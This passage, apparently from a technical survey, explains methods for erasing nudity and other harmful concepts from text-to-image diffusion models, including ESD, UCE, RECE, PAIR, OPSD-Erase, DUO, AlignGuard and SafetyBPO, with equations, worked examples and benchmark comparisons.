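The derivation describes everything the model produces, but the training sets only its prediction for one prompt. How much this affects other prompts depends on which weights change. Cross-attention layers contribute to an object only when the prompt names it, while other layers contribute even when it doesn't. ESD therefore has two versions. ESD-x trains the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains all the other layers of the denoiser.

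ESD-x suits concepts that people request by name, such as an artist's style. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh, ESD-u also removed aspects of his style from pictures in other artists' styles, while ESD-x left those pictures nearly unchanged. Erasing a phrase with ESD-x can also reduce how often the concept appears when a prompt words it differently. The researchers erased five descriptions of the Eiffel Tower, such as "Famous Tower in Paris", each in a separate model. When they then asked for the tower by name, it appeared in 79 of 100 images from the original model and an average of 38 of 100 from the edited ones.

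Erasing nudity calls for ESD-u because nudity often appears unprompted. Most I2P prompts never mention it, so an edit tied to particular words misses many cases. The table gives the inappropriate probability (IP) for I2P's sexual category after Gandikota and colleagues erased "nudity" from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Model | Strength | IP, sexual category |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.35 |
| ESD-x | 3 | 0.23 |
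| ESD-u | 1 | 0.16 |
| ESD-u | 3 | 0.12 |
| ESD-u | 10 | 0.08 |

At the same strength of 3, ESD-u reduced the rate by about twice as much as ESD-x.

Over all the I2P prompts, ESD-u at strength 1 reduced the number of images with exposed body parts by 83%, from 796 to 134. The retrained Stable Diffusion 2.0 produced 417. The reduction was 88% at strength 3 and 92% at strength 10, but pictures of harmless objects got worse as the strength increased.

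Gandikota and colleagues also erased SLD's whole list of 20 terms. At strength 1, this lowered the IP for shocking content from 0.52 to 0.16, while erasing only "nudity" lowered it to 0.41. The IP for sexual content was only slightly higher with the whole list (0.17) than with "nudity" alone (0.16), unlike with SLD in the tests by Xiang and colleagues.

### Solving for the new weights directly

ESD finds its weights by gradual training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, calculated them in a single step. Their method, UCE, changes only the two matrices in each cross-attention layer that turn the vectors of the prompt into keys and values. Each matrix W multiplies a text vector c to give Wc. UCE looks for the W that minimizes

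$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - W_{\text{old}}\, c_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W_{\text{old}}\, c_j \rVert^2$$

The first sum covers E, the concepts to erase. It redirects each concept c_i so that the new matrix gives the same output for it as the old matrix gave for a replacement, c_i*. For nudity, the replacement is the empty prompt. For an artist's name, it can be a general word such as "art". The second sum covers P, the concepts to preserve, whose outputs should stay the same.

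Both sums are squared errors in W, so setting the derivative to zero gives the answer directly:

$$W = \Big(\sum_{E} W_{\text{old}}\, c_i^* c_i^T + \sum_{P} W_{\text{old}}\, c_j c_j^T\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} c_i c_i^T + \sum_{P} c_j c_j^T\Big)^{-1}$$

The whole edit takes less than a minute. Later versions add a penalty on the overall change in W. As *Empty SPACE* (2026) explains, this penalty helps preserve other concepts and guarantees that the inverse in the solution exists.

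UCE's preservation list protects the concepts on it, but erasing a concept can still change others that aren't listed. Suppose that text vectors have two numbers, that a matrix turns them into one, and that the old matrix is (2, 1). "Nudity" is (1, 0) and "person" is (0.6, 0.8), so both give an output of 2. If UCE redirects "nudity" to an output of 0 and preserves "person", the only solution is the matrix (0, 2.5). This changes the output for "sky", which is (0, 1) and was on neither list, from 1 to 2.5. Real text vectors have hundreds of numbers, which leaves far more room to avoid such side effects, but there is still a limit. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues could erase about 100 artists from one model, but erasing 500 severely degraded its pictures.

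### Erasing what the first edit missed

After UCE, the prompt "nudity" produces landscapes or other unrelated pictures. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, showed that the edited model can still draw nudity if it receives a different text vector. They looked for a vector c′ that has the same effect in the edited model as "nudity" had in the original:

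$$\min_{c'} \sum_i \lVert W_i^{\text{new}} c' - W_i^{\text{old}} c \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert c' \rVert^2$$

The sum runs over the key and value matrices of all the cross-attention layers. In the tiny example, the edited matrix (0, 2.5) maps the vector (0, 0.8) to 2, which is the output "nudity" gave before the edit.

Their method, RECE, finds c′ with another direct calculation, erases it using UCE's formula and then repeats the search on the newly edited model. It does this three times for nudity. The last term in the search keeps c′ short, because erasing a short vector changes the matrices less. Without this term, the edited model had trouble drawing unrelated things. The researchers report that the whole procedure takes about three seconds.

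Gong and colleagues made one image for each I2P prompt and counted the body parts that NudeNet detected. These included bare feet, bellies and armpits, which made up more than half of the original total, so the third column leaves them out.

| Model | All body parts | Breasts, buttocks and genitals | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 646 | 304 | – |
| UCE | 186 | 75 | 1.82 |
| ESD-u | 121 | 33 | 3.73 |
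| RECE | 66 | 18 | 2.82 |

RECE removed far more than UCE on both counts. FID here compares each model's pictures with the original model's, so a low value means harmless pictures changed little. RECE changed them more than UCE did but less than ESD-u did.

The results also support the reasoning behind ESD-u. UCE changes only the cross-attention layers, and it left more than twice as much nudity as ESD-u did. RECE changes only those layers too, but it more than closes that gap by erasing other vectors that lead to nudity as well as the one for the word itself.

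### Erasing many concepts at once

UCE's direct solution has difficulty with very large numbers of concepts and with complex ones, according to *ACE* (2025). *MACE* (2024), short for "Mass Concept Erasure", divides the work into three stages:

1. **Redirect the words.** A calculation similar to UCE's changes the key and value matrices. As *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) describes it, each target concept gets the output of a surrogate, while a set of retained concepts keeps its own. This reduces the attention that the picture still pays to the target.
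2. **Train one LoRA per concept.** Each LoRA learns to reduce the attention between its concept and the parts of the picture where the concept appears. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) calls these parts masked attention maps.
3. **Merge the LoRAs.** Simply adding many LoRAs together could make them disturb one another, so a final direct calculation combines them into one set of weights.

MACE can erase up to 100 concepts this way, but it needs a separate training run for each one, which *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes as compute-intensive. The same paper notes that MACE's training relies on a denoising schedule, so it doesn't work on image generators that aren't diffusion models. UCE works on any architecture whose cross-attention uses matrices of this kind.

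### Protecting everything else

UCE balances erasing against preserving, so improving one can worsen the other. *HOSE* (Wei, Li and colleagues, November 2026) tried to separate the two goals by restricting the edit to directions that ordinary prompts hardly use.

HOSE begins with the text vectors of a sample of COCO captions, which stand for general knowledge. It collects them as the columns of a matrix C_P and computes the eigenvectors of C_P C_Pᵀ. An eigenvector with a large eigenvalue is a direction that many captions share, and one with a small eigenvalue is a direction that few of them use. Let U contain the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues fall below a threshold. The edited matrix is then

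$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \Delta W\, U U^T$$

Multiplying by UUᵀ keeps only the part of a text vector that lies in the rarely used directions. For an ordinary caption this part is close to zero, so the output barely changes. HOSE calculates the ΔW that brings the output for the harmful text closest to the output for its safe replacement. Finding the directions takes about three hours, but HOSE can reuse them, so each further concept takes five seconds.

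HOSE uses a threshold of 5% of the largest eigenvalue in the denoiser's early layers and 20% in most of the deep ones, because errors in the early layers pass through every later layer. When Wei and colleagues added equal amounts of noise to different layers, noise in the early ones disturbed the result most. At 20%, the edit can still change directions that captions use to some extent, so the separation is only approximate.

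Wei and colleagues erased nudity and violence together from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested the result on I2P. SPEED, an earlier method, restricts its edits in a similar way but treats every layer alike.

| Method | Body parts | Of these, female breasts | Share flagged as harmful | FID on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 560 | 236 | 3.86% | 32.57 |
| ESD | 147 | 28 | 3.49% | 45.22 |
| UCE | 159 | 38 | 1.82% | 38.60 |
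| RECE | 98 | 20 | 1.49% | 40.37 |
| SPEED | 109 | 30 | 1.93% | 37.82 |
| HOSE | 116 | 56 | 2.14% | 34.87 |

HOSE kept picture quality closest to the original's and removed 79% of the detected body parts. That figure makes HOSE look safer than it is. It left more exposed female breasts than any of the other methods and produced a higher share of harmful images than UCE.

The threshold mainly controls the trade-off between erasure and image quality. With the 20% threshold in every layer, only 54 body parts remained, but FID rose to 40.28. With 5% in every layer, 178 remained and FID was 31.26, slightly better than the original's. Varying the threshold by depth gives results in between.

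The ranking also depends on the minimum confidence required to count a detection, which is 0.7 in the table. At 0.5, HOSE had the fewest detections (391, against 395 for UCE and 422 for RECE), and at 0.8 the three methods were within one detection of each other. Some of these counts look unreliable, so small differences between methods mean little. For the original model, the reported number of female breasts rises from 216 at 0.5 to 236 at 0.7, but a stricter threshold cannot produce more detections on the same images.

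### Saying what should replace the concept

ESD pushes the model away from nudity without specifying what to draw instead, and UCE redirects the word for nudity to an empty prompt. With either method, the person in the picture may change or vanish along with the nudity. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (Kim, Cha and colleagues, February 2026) presents PAIR, a method that uses unsafe-safe pairs to specify the replacement.

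To make the pairs, the researchers generated 1,100 nude images with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and discarded 27 in which a classifier found no nudity. They then used an image-editing model to add clothes to the people while keeping the rest of the scene. Finally, they dropped the 73 pairs that matched least well, leaving 1,000.

PAIR puts the safe image where ESD has the empty prompt:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_f) \leftarrow \epsilon^*_{\text{safe}} - \eta\,\big(\epsilon^*_{\text{unsafe}} - \epsilon^*_{\text{safe}}\big)$$

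Here c_f is the unsafe caption, and z_t is the unsafe image with noise added. The frozen model makes each prediction on the right-hand side from a caption and its image, using an add-on that lets the denoiser take images as input. A second training phase repeats this with captions alone, since users will supply only text.

In the earlier example, the prediction for "nudity" was 0.05. If the prediction for the same person with clothes on is 0.04, PAIR's target at strength 1 is 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03, while ESD's is −0.05. At strength 7, which Kim and colleagues use, PAIR's target is −0.03 and ESD's is −0.35. The two images share almost everything except the nudity, so subtracting one prediction from the other leaves the rest of the scene nearly unchanged.

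PAIR trains only 0.05% of the model's parameters, using a variant of LoRA that handles the length and direction of the weight vectors separately. Kim and colleagues noticed that larger changes in direction went with larger changes to the layout of the pictures, so they measure which directions matter for unsafe images but not for safe ones, and start training from those directions.

On I2P prompts, PAIR lowered the share of images with nudity from 51.00% to 2.67%, compared with 6.33% for RECE and 8.00% for ESD. It matched MACE's 2.67% with better picture quality. When used to erase nudity and Van Gogh's style together, PAIR left less nudity than MACE (3.67% against 5.00%) but kept the style in 2.50% of images, while MACE removed it completely.

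The pairs account for much of the effect. With a standard LoRA, replacing ESD's target with the paired one reduced the nudity rate from 12.00% to 4.33%. The full method reached 6.67% with just 100 pairs, and 10,000 pairs did only slightly better than 1,000. Even when Kim and colleagues corrupted every pair, for instance by swapping the two images, the rate was 11.33%, presumably because the captions still described what to avoid and what to draw.

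The evidence that PAIR preserves the rest of the picture comes more from human judgement than from measurements. PAIR and ESD scored almost the same on structural similarity to the original image (75.11 and 74.61). But when 50 people compared the results of four methods, they chose PAIR's image 49.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. PAIR had the lowest CLIPScore of the six erasure methods in the main test, so its pictures of harmless subjects matched their prompts slightly less well.

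The experiments also qualify the case for ESD-u. PAIR normally trains the cross-attention layers. When Kim and colleagues trained the other layers instead, the nudity rate fell only from 2.67% to 2.00%, and FID worsened from 16.93 to 21.39. Training the cross-attention layers may be enough even for nudity when the model is given a specific replacement to learn.

PAIR also works on newer models. It reduced the nudity rate from 30.00% to 12.00% on SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model, and from 37.00% to 5.67% on FLUX.1-dev. ESD reduced it to 18.00% on SDXL and 9.33% on FLUX.1-dev.

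### Training on the path the model takes

Each denoising step starts from the result of the last one, so an edited model soon reaches latents that the original would never have produced. If training didn't cover these latents, the model may not behave as intended on them, and errors can build up from step to step. *OPSD-Erase* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, November 2026) addresses this problem by training the model on the latents it reaches itself.

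Each training example is a pair of prompts that differ only in their subject, such as an unclothed and a clothed person. The model being edited, called the student, starts from noise and follows the unsafe prompt for ten steps. At every latent z_j along the way, a frozen copy of the original shows where the next step would lead with the safe prompt. The student learns to take the same step:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \mu_\theta(z_j, c_{\text{unsafe}}) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(z_j, c_{\text{safe}})\rVert^2\Big]$$

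Here μ is the latent that the student (θ) or the frozen reference produces after one step. Half of the training examples are harmless prompts, such as "a teapot on a table", on which the student should match the reference exactly. The student's changes are in a LoRA on the attention layers.

Because the loss compares where each step leads, it also applies to models that don't predict noise. Zheng and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and on Z-Image, a 2025 model that predicts a velocity, meaning how fast and in what direction the latent should move. The table shows the share of images in which NudeNet found sexual content. "ESD-style" is the researchers' own adaptation of ESD to Z-Image.

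| Model | Method | I2P prompts | Ring-A-Bell jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | None | 34.69% | 59.49% |
| | UCE | 8.16% | 13.92% |
| | MACE | 7.09% | 10.13% |
| | RECE | 6.34% | 6.33% |
| | OPSD-Erase | 0.54% | 0.00% |
| Z-Image | None | 10.63% | 41.77% |
| | ESD-style | 1.83% | 19.00% |
| | OPSD-Erase | 1.07% | 1.27% |

On Stable Diffusion, FID barely changed (27.18 to 27.23). The same study reports a rate of 31.15% on I2P for ESD, almost no improvement on the unprotected model. This result is so far from those of every other test of ESD that the comparison probably used an unsuitable version, perhaps ESD-x.

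Erasing all seven I2P categories was harder. On Z-Image, OPSD-Erase reduced the share of unsafe images from 12.2% to 4.1%. The ESD-style method reached 1.3%, but only by badly damaging the model. Its score on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the objects the prompt asks for, dropped from 61.21 to 14.48, compared with a drop to 55.23 for OPSD-Erase.

Zheng and colleagues used everyday objects to check whether the erasure depends on the wording of the training prompts. They used simple English templates to train Z-Image to draw a dog when asked for a cat, and tested it with Chinese prompts and English sentences that had a different structure. Cats still appeared in 0.5% of the images, compared with 52% for the ESD-style method. OPSD-Erase also removed ten objects from one model completely, whether it erased them together or one after another.

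It is less clear how much of this success comes from training on the student's own latents. Zheng and colleagues measured how far several edited models strayed from the safe step during sampling, and found large errors in three earlier methods, including UCE. They didn't measure ESD, which already takes its training latents from the model it is editing. OPSD-Erase also differs from ESD in having a specific safe replacement and training on harmless prompts. The paper has no experiment that keeps these features and changes only the source of the latents.

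Kim and colleagues ran this kind of comparison for PAIR and got the opposite result. Adding noise to the prepared unsafe images gave a nudity rate of 2.67%, while latents from step-by-step sampling gave 6.33%. PAIR's targets refer to particular images, which a freshly sampled latent wouldn't resemble, so the result may not apply to OPSD-Erase. Both methods use a specific safe replacement, so the choice of replacement is important. Zheng and colleagues warn that a poor one can teach the model an unnatural or biased substitute.

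## Training on pairs of safe and unsafe images

PAIR turns each pair of images into an exact target for the denoiser's prediction. Preference optimization uses the same kind of pair, but only trains the model to make the safe image more likely relative to the unsafe one. The technique comes from language models, which developers train on people's choices between two answers. For image safety, developers usually don't need to collect people's choices, because they always treat the safe image as the preferred one.

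### From a comparison to a loss

The standard technique is direct preference optimization (DPO). It builds on the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which turns scores into the probability of winning a comparison. If a safe image x_s has the score r_s and an unsafe image x_u has the score r_u, the safe one wins with probability

$$P(x_s \succ x_u) = \frac{e^{r_s}}{e^{r_s}+e^{r_u}} = \sigma(r_s - r_u), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

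Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%.

An older approach trains a separate network, called a reward model, to predict these scores, and then trains the generator to earn high ones. A penalty of strength β keeps the generator close to the reference model. DPO needs no separate reward model, because this penalized problem has a known solution. The best generator p gives an image x, for the prompt c, the probability

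$$p(x \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\; p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)\; e^{\,r(x,c)/\beta}$$

where Z(c) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

$$r(x,c) = \beta \log \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c)$$

An image's score is therefore a measure of how much more likely the trained model makes it than the reference model does. Z(c) is the same for both images, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability with these scores filled in:

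$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x_s \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_s \mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x_u \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_u \mid c)}\right)$$

Diffusion models can't easily compute the probability of a finished image, because many denoising paths lead to it. The diffusion version of DPO uses the probabilities of single denoising steps instead. *Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that each step follows a normal distribution, so the logarithm of its probability falls as the squared error of the noise prediction rises. An image is therefore more likely under the model when the model denoises it with less error.

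Let E_θ(x) be the squared error of the model in training on a noisy version of image x, and E_ref(x) the error of the reference model on the same noisy image. The loss becomes

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\Big(-B\,\big[\,(E_\theta(x_s) - E_{\text{ref}}(x_s)) - (E_\theta(x_u) - E_{\text{ref}}(x_u))\,\big]\Big)$$

where the weight B combines β with several constants. At each training step, the program adds the same amount of noise to both images of a pair and runs both models on each. This produces the four errors in the formula.

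### A worked example

Suppose B is 5000. Before training, the two models are identical, so both differences are zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. The table shows this starting point and two ways training could change the errors.

| Change in error on the safe image | Change in error on the unsafe image | Value inside σ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| −0.0001 | +0.0001 | 1 | 0.313 |
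| +0.0001 | +0.0003 | 1 | 0.313 |

In the second row, the model has become slightly better at denoising the safe image and slightly worse at the unsafe one. The bracket is −0.0001 − 0.0001 = −0.0002, and multiplying by −5000 gives 1. The loss falls to −log σ(1) = 0.313.

The weight determines how far the model has to move from the reference before the updates weaken. The strength of each update is proportional to 1 − σ(a), where a is the value inside σ. This factor is 0.5 at the start, 0.27 when a reaches 1 and 0.02 when it reaches 4. With a weight of 500, the changes in the second row would reduce the loss only to 0.644, so training would keep pushing the model further from the reference. A weight that is too small can therefore damage the model, and one that is too large changes it very little.

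In the third row, the model has become worse at both images, but the loss is the same as in the second row because the formula depends only on the difference between the two changes.

### When both images get worse

Training can easily drift towards the outcome in the third row. The original model already predicts the noise fairly well, so the error on the safe image can't fall far before it reaches zero, while the error on the unsafe image can rise much further. The easiest way to widen the gap may be to greatly increase the error on the unsafe image, even if the error on the safe image also rises.

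Fu and colleagues saw this happen when they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of people's choices between generated images. Both errors tended to rise during training while the gap widened as intended. After long training, the pictures had saturated colours and unnatural textures.

Their remedy is to weaken the push away from the rejected image whenever it would harm the preferred one. Let g_s and g_u be the gradients of the two errors, which are the directions in weight space that raise each error fastest. An update with step size η moves the weights by −η(g_s − λg_u), where λ is the strength of the push away from the rejected image. To a first approximation, the error on the preferred image changes by

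$$\Delta E_s \approx -\eta\,\big(\lVert g_s\rVert^2 - \lambda\, g_s \cdot g_u\big)$$

This change is zero or negative as long as

$$\lambda \le \frac{\lVert g_s\rVert^2}{g_s \cdot g_u}$$

If g_s · g_u is zero or negative, no value of λ raises the preferred image's error. If it is positive, the error rises when λ exceeds a limit. For example, if ‖g_s‖² is 1 and g_s · g_u is 2, a full-strength push (λ = 1) raises the error by η, while λ = 0.5 leaves it unchanged.

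Computing these gradients for every weight made a training step take 72% longer. Fu and colleagues therefore use the gradients with respect to the denoiser's predictions, which training already calculates. This is an approximation, so they multiply the limit by a safety margin, which was 0.1 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. In the example, that would reduce λ from 0.5 to 0.05.

The safeguard improved the pictures considerably. On ImageReward, an automatic score that estimates human preferences, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored −0.05 before training, 0.17 after ordinary DPO and 0.62 after DPO with the safeguard. However, ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't push away from rejected images, scored 0.66. Because the multiplier is so small, much of the improvement may come from learning less from the rejected images. Results from the larger SDXL model are better evidence for using comparisons. Supervised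 fine-tuning lowered its score from 0.90 to 0.85, while DPO with the safeguard raised it to 1.03.

None of these experiments used safety data. Unsafe-safe pairs may be especially prone to this problem because the two images share most of their content, so their gradients probably point in similar directions. But pushing the model away from the unsafe image also helps make it safer, so weakening that push could leave more unsafe content in its images.

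### Why the model needs a safe example

An unsafe image alone doesn't show the model what to forget. If developers train a model to avoid a picture of a naked woman in a forest, it could learn to avoid nudity, women or forests. *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* addresses this ambiguity with a second picture that keeps the woman and the forest but not the nudity. Its method, DUO, makes each pair in three steps:

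1. **Start with an unsafe image.** The developers collect one or generate it with the model.
2. **Add some noise.** They stop well short of pure noise, so the details disappear but the overall layout remains.
3. **Remove the noise safely.** The model denoises the picture again, this time with guidance that steers it away from the unsafe content.

The technique for partly re-noising an image is called SDEdit, according to CLOVA (2025), the AI division of the South Korean company Naver. The amount of noise has to suit the picture, because too little leaves the nudity in place and too much produces a picture that no longer resembles the original.

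DUO then applies the DPO loss, with the safe image as preferred. Because the image pairs define what the model should forget, the protection should depend less on how a prompt is worded. This is DUO's main advantage over methods that erase a concept by name, which jailbreak prompts can often bypass.

DUO also adds a term that keeps the model's predictions for pure noise close to those of the reference model:

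$$L_{\text{preserve}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_T) - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(z_T)\rVert^2$$

Here z_T is a latent at the highest noise level. It contains no trace of either image, so training has nothing unsafe to remove there. The first denoising steps largely determine a picture's composition, so preserving them helps protect harmless pictures.

In tests on nudity and violence, DUO withstood several kinds of jailbreak attack without significantly worsening FID or CLIPScore on unrelated subjects. Violent images are probably harder to pair this way than nude ones, because dressing a person changes a small part of the picture, while turning a fight into a peaceful scene may change most of it.

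Liu and colleagues tested how much the choice of safe image matters in their method, AlignGuard. Developers usually train language models to refuse harmful requests. The team tried two visual equivalents of a refusal as the preferred image: a completely black picture, and the unsafe picture with a warning sign on top. The table shows the results on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with IP measured on the team's own unsafe prompts and quality on COCO captions.

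| Preferred image | IP | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired safe image | 0.07 | 70.96 | 32.32 |
| Warning sign | 0.16 | 70.01 | 33.05 |
| Black image | 0.21 | 85.38 | 31.22 |

The paired image suppressed unsafe content by far the best. Black images did the most harm to ordinary pictures. The warning sign preserved quality slightly better than the paired image, but it covered only part of the unsafe picture, so training may have taught the model to keep drawing some of the unsafe content along with the sign.

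Even a well-matched safe image creates a problem if the model sees it only with the unsafe prompt. The safe image doesn't show what that prompt asks for, so training on it rewards the model for ignoring the text. AlignGuard therefore uses every pair twice, with the safe image preferred each time:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}}(x_s \succ x_u \mid c_u) + L_{\text{DPO}}(x_s \succ x_u \mid c_s)$$

Here c_u is the unsafe prompt and c_s is a safe version of it. With the safe prompt, the preferred image is also the one that matches the text, so the model keeps learning to follow instructions. Removing the second term worsened FID from 70.96 to 74.82 and lowered CLIPScore from 32.32 to 30.78. It also raised IP from 0.07 to 0.16, so the term made the model considerably safer, although it was intended to protect harmless pictures.

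### Covering hundreds of harmful concepts

AlignGuard applies this training to 723 harmful concepts in the same seven categories as I2P. Liu and colleagues first released it as SafetyDPO, and the computer vision conference ICCV listed it under that title in 2025 (*SafetyDPO*). They had a language model write short captions containing each concept, such as "blood" or "bully", and told it to choose the offensive meaning of any ambiguous word. They then had a language model rewrite each caption without the harmful content. This produced 23,690 pairs of prompts, 15,690 for training and 8,000 for testing. The image generator they wanted to make safer drew a picture for each prompt in a pair.

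This process needs no human labelling, but it doesn't guarantee that the pictures match. Under the rewriting instructions, the new caption should be "a very positive statement" and can mean the opposite of the original. The two images also come from separate prompts, whereas DUO makes its safe image from the unsafe one. Some AlignGuard pairs may therefore differ in much more than the harmful content.

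Training on all the concepts together worked less well than training on one category at a time. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because what is harmful often depends on context. A knife, for example, is harmless in a kitchen but not in a scene of harassment. They therefore trained a separate LoRA for each of the seven categories and merged them afterwards.

Their merging method, Co-Merge, chooses between the LoRAs neuron by neuron:

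1. Run 100 unsafe prompts, spread evenly over the categories, through the model with each LoRA in turn.
2. For each prompt and each neuron position, record which LoRA has the strongest activation there.
3. Fill each position in the merged LoRA with the neuron from the LoRA that was strongest most often.

If the violence LoRA is strongest at one position for 45 of the 100 prompts and no other LoRA is strongest there as often, the merged LoRA takes the violence LoRA's neuron at that position and discards the other six. The reasoning is that different neurons deal with different harms, so one LoRA can hold the most useful parts of all seven. Using ten prompts gave almost the same IP as using 100 (0.08 compared with 0.07).

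The table compares the merged LoRA with several others on the test prompts.

| LoRA | Average IP over the seven categories |
|---|---|
| None | 0.51 |
| Hate only | 0.14 |
| Sexual only | 0.20 |
| Self-harm only | 0.23 |
| One LoRA trained on all categories | 0.20 |
| Seven LoRAs merged with Co-Merge | 0.07 |

(Liu and colleagues report an average of 0.16 for the single LoRA trained on everything. None of its seven category scores is below 0.16 and most are above 0.20, so the table gives their actual mean.)

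Each LoRA also protected against harms outside its own category. The one for hate reduced the IP of sexual prompts to 0.11, lower than the 0.16 from the LoRA for sexual content. Liu and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the categories, such as the blood often shown in pictures of both violence and self-harm. By contrast, when Xiang and colleagues steered sampling with a text about hate, sexual content did not decrease. This may be because AlignGuard's LoRA for hate trained on thousands of pictures, some of them probably sexual, while the sampling method used only a few words.

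The method used to combine the LoRAs greatly affects the results. Simple averaging gave an IP of 0.14 with good picture quality, but task vectors produced a collapsed model with a CLIPScore of 4.80. TIES almost matched Co-Merge on safety, with an IP of 0.09, but damaged the pictures more, with an FID of 79.79.

The evidence on how much data AlignGuard needs is less clear. Liu and colleagues conclude that more data helps, but their results don't show a steady improvement. IP was 0.10 with a tenth of the data, 0.16 with a quarter, 0.17 with half and 0.07 with all of it. CLIPScore stayed near 27 with up to half the data and rose to 32 with all of it. Differences between training runs may account for some of this variation.

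Changing the size of the LoRAs has more predictable effects. Their size is set by their rank, which limits how complex a change the added weights can make. Liu and colleagues used a rank of 4. Doubling it to 8 lowered IP to 0.03 but raised FID from 70.96 to 73.42. A rank of 16 raised FID to 77.67 with no further gain in safety.

### Weighing quality against harm

If the safe image always wins, the model also learns from its faults. A safe picture may be dull, badly drawn or unrelated to the prompt, and DPO still makes it more likely. Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Path to Reconciling Quality and Safety in Text-to-Image Generation*, therefore choose the winner with a combined reward:

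$$R_\lambda(c, x) = R(c, x) - \lambda\, C(x)$$

R measures the quality of image x and its match to prompt c, and C measures how harmful the image is. R comes from PickScore, a network trained on people's choices between images. Ruan and colleagues trained a second network to estimate C, using 90,000 pairs in which GPT-4o had judged which image was more harmful. C is positive for harmful images and negative for safe ones. An extra training term pulls C towards the same value for all safe images, so that small differences between them don't decide many comparisons.

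Their method, T2I-SPO, calculates the combined reward for both images in a pair and makes the one with the higher reward the preferred image. It then trains with the ordinary DPO loss. (The published formula lacks the minus sign in front of the weight. With a positive weight, it would teach the model the opposite preference.)

Suppose a harmful image has a quality of 21 and a cost of 5. The table compares this image with two possible safe partners, using Ruan and colleagues' λ value of 0.15.

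| Image | Quality | Cost | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 21 | 5 | 20.25 |
| Safe, slightly lower quality | 20 | −6 | 20.90 |
| Safe, much lower quality | 19 | −6 | 19.90 |

The harmful image loses to the first safe image but beats the second. T2I-SPO can therefore train a model to prefer a harmful picture if the safe alternative is poor enough. Ruan and colleagues want to avoid models that spoil legitimate requests, such as one for Giorgione's *Sleeping Venus*, a painting of a nude goddess. With their solution, an operator who wants to rule out some kind of content completely shouldn't rely on a small λ.

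The loss uses only the order of the two rewards, so a small difference between them counts as much as a large one. Changing λ affects training only when it reverses the order of a pair. Once λ is large enough that every safe image ranks above the harmful image it is paired with, T2I-SPO treats those pairs as ordinary safety DPO does. In the researchers' tests, a lower λ led to more unsafe images, and a very high λ lowered CLIPScore.

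T2I-SPO also uses more closely matched pairs than AlignGuard. GPT-4 rewrites a harmful prompt, and SDXL then creates the safe picture from the harmful one, which preserves the background, composition and style. This is close to DUO's approach. The training set contains 8,265 of these pairs and 2,495 pairs of harmless images from Pick-a-Pic that differ in quality. When the model learns a pair slowly, the program adds altered copies of it, for example with sharper edges or different colours.

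Ruan and colleagues report that T2I-SPO produces fewer unsafe images than AlignGuard on sexual prompts but more across all seven I2P categories. They also rank the methods by their own score, which combines PickScore with their estimate of harm. T2I-SPO comes first, but it has an advantage because they used the same two networks to choose the winning images in its training data.

### Training a second model on the unsafe side

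Preference training usually produces one model, which favours safe images. In *SafetyBPO*, Wu, Zhu and Zhang (2026) train two models on the same kind of data. One learns the usual preference, while the negative model learns the reverse, which makes it more likely to generate unsafe images.

Classifier-free guidance moves towards one prediction and away from another, but ordinary preference training improves only the first. *Diffusion-NPO* (Wang, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduced a remedy, which it used to improve general picture quality. *Diffusion Negative Preference Optimization Made Simple* (Tee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes this remedy as training a separate model with inverted labels, which here means that the model learns to prefer the unsafe image in each pair. During sampling, guidance moves away from this model's prediction, as it would from the prediction for a negative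 prompt. Because this model has learned from pictures what unsafe content looks like, it should give a more accurate direction to avoid than a list of unsafe words does.

SafetyBPO uses preferences at two levels. Image-level preferences compare a safe picture with an unsafe one, and text-level preferences work through the prompts. The supplement to *SafetyBPO* reports how each affects the IP on I2P, which was 0.38 for the unprotected model. In the positive model, image-level preferences reduced the IP to 0.26, while text-level preferences reduced it only to 0.34 and the pictures became distorted. Adding a negative model with one kind of preference lowered the IP to 0.21 or 0.17, depending on the kind, and using both kinds lowered it to 0.11.

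Wu and colleagues attribute the distortion to text-level preferences, which train the model on what to avoid but not on what to draw. DUO solves the same problem with a second picture. The problem matters less for the negative model, which only has to represent what the other model should avoid.

Unlike single-model training, this method requires an operator to load both models to get the full protection. The negative model is designed to lean towards harmful pictures, so anyone who publishes the pair releases a model that may be more dangerous than the original.

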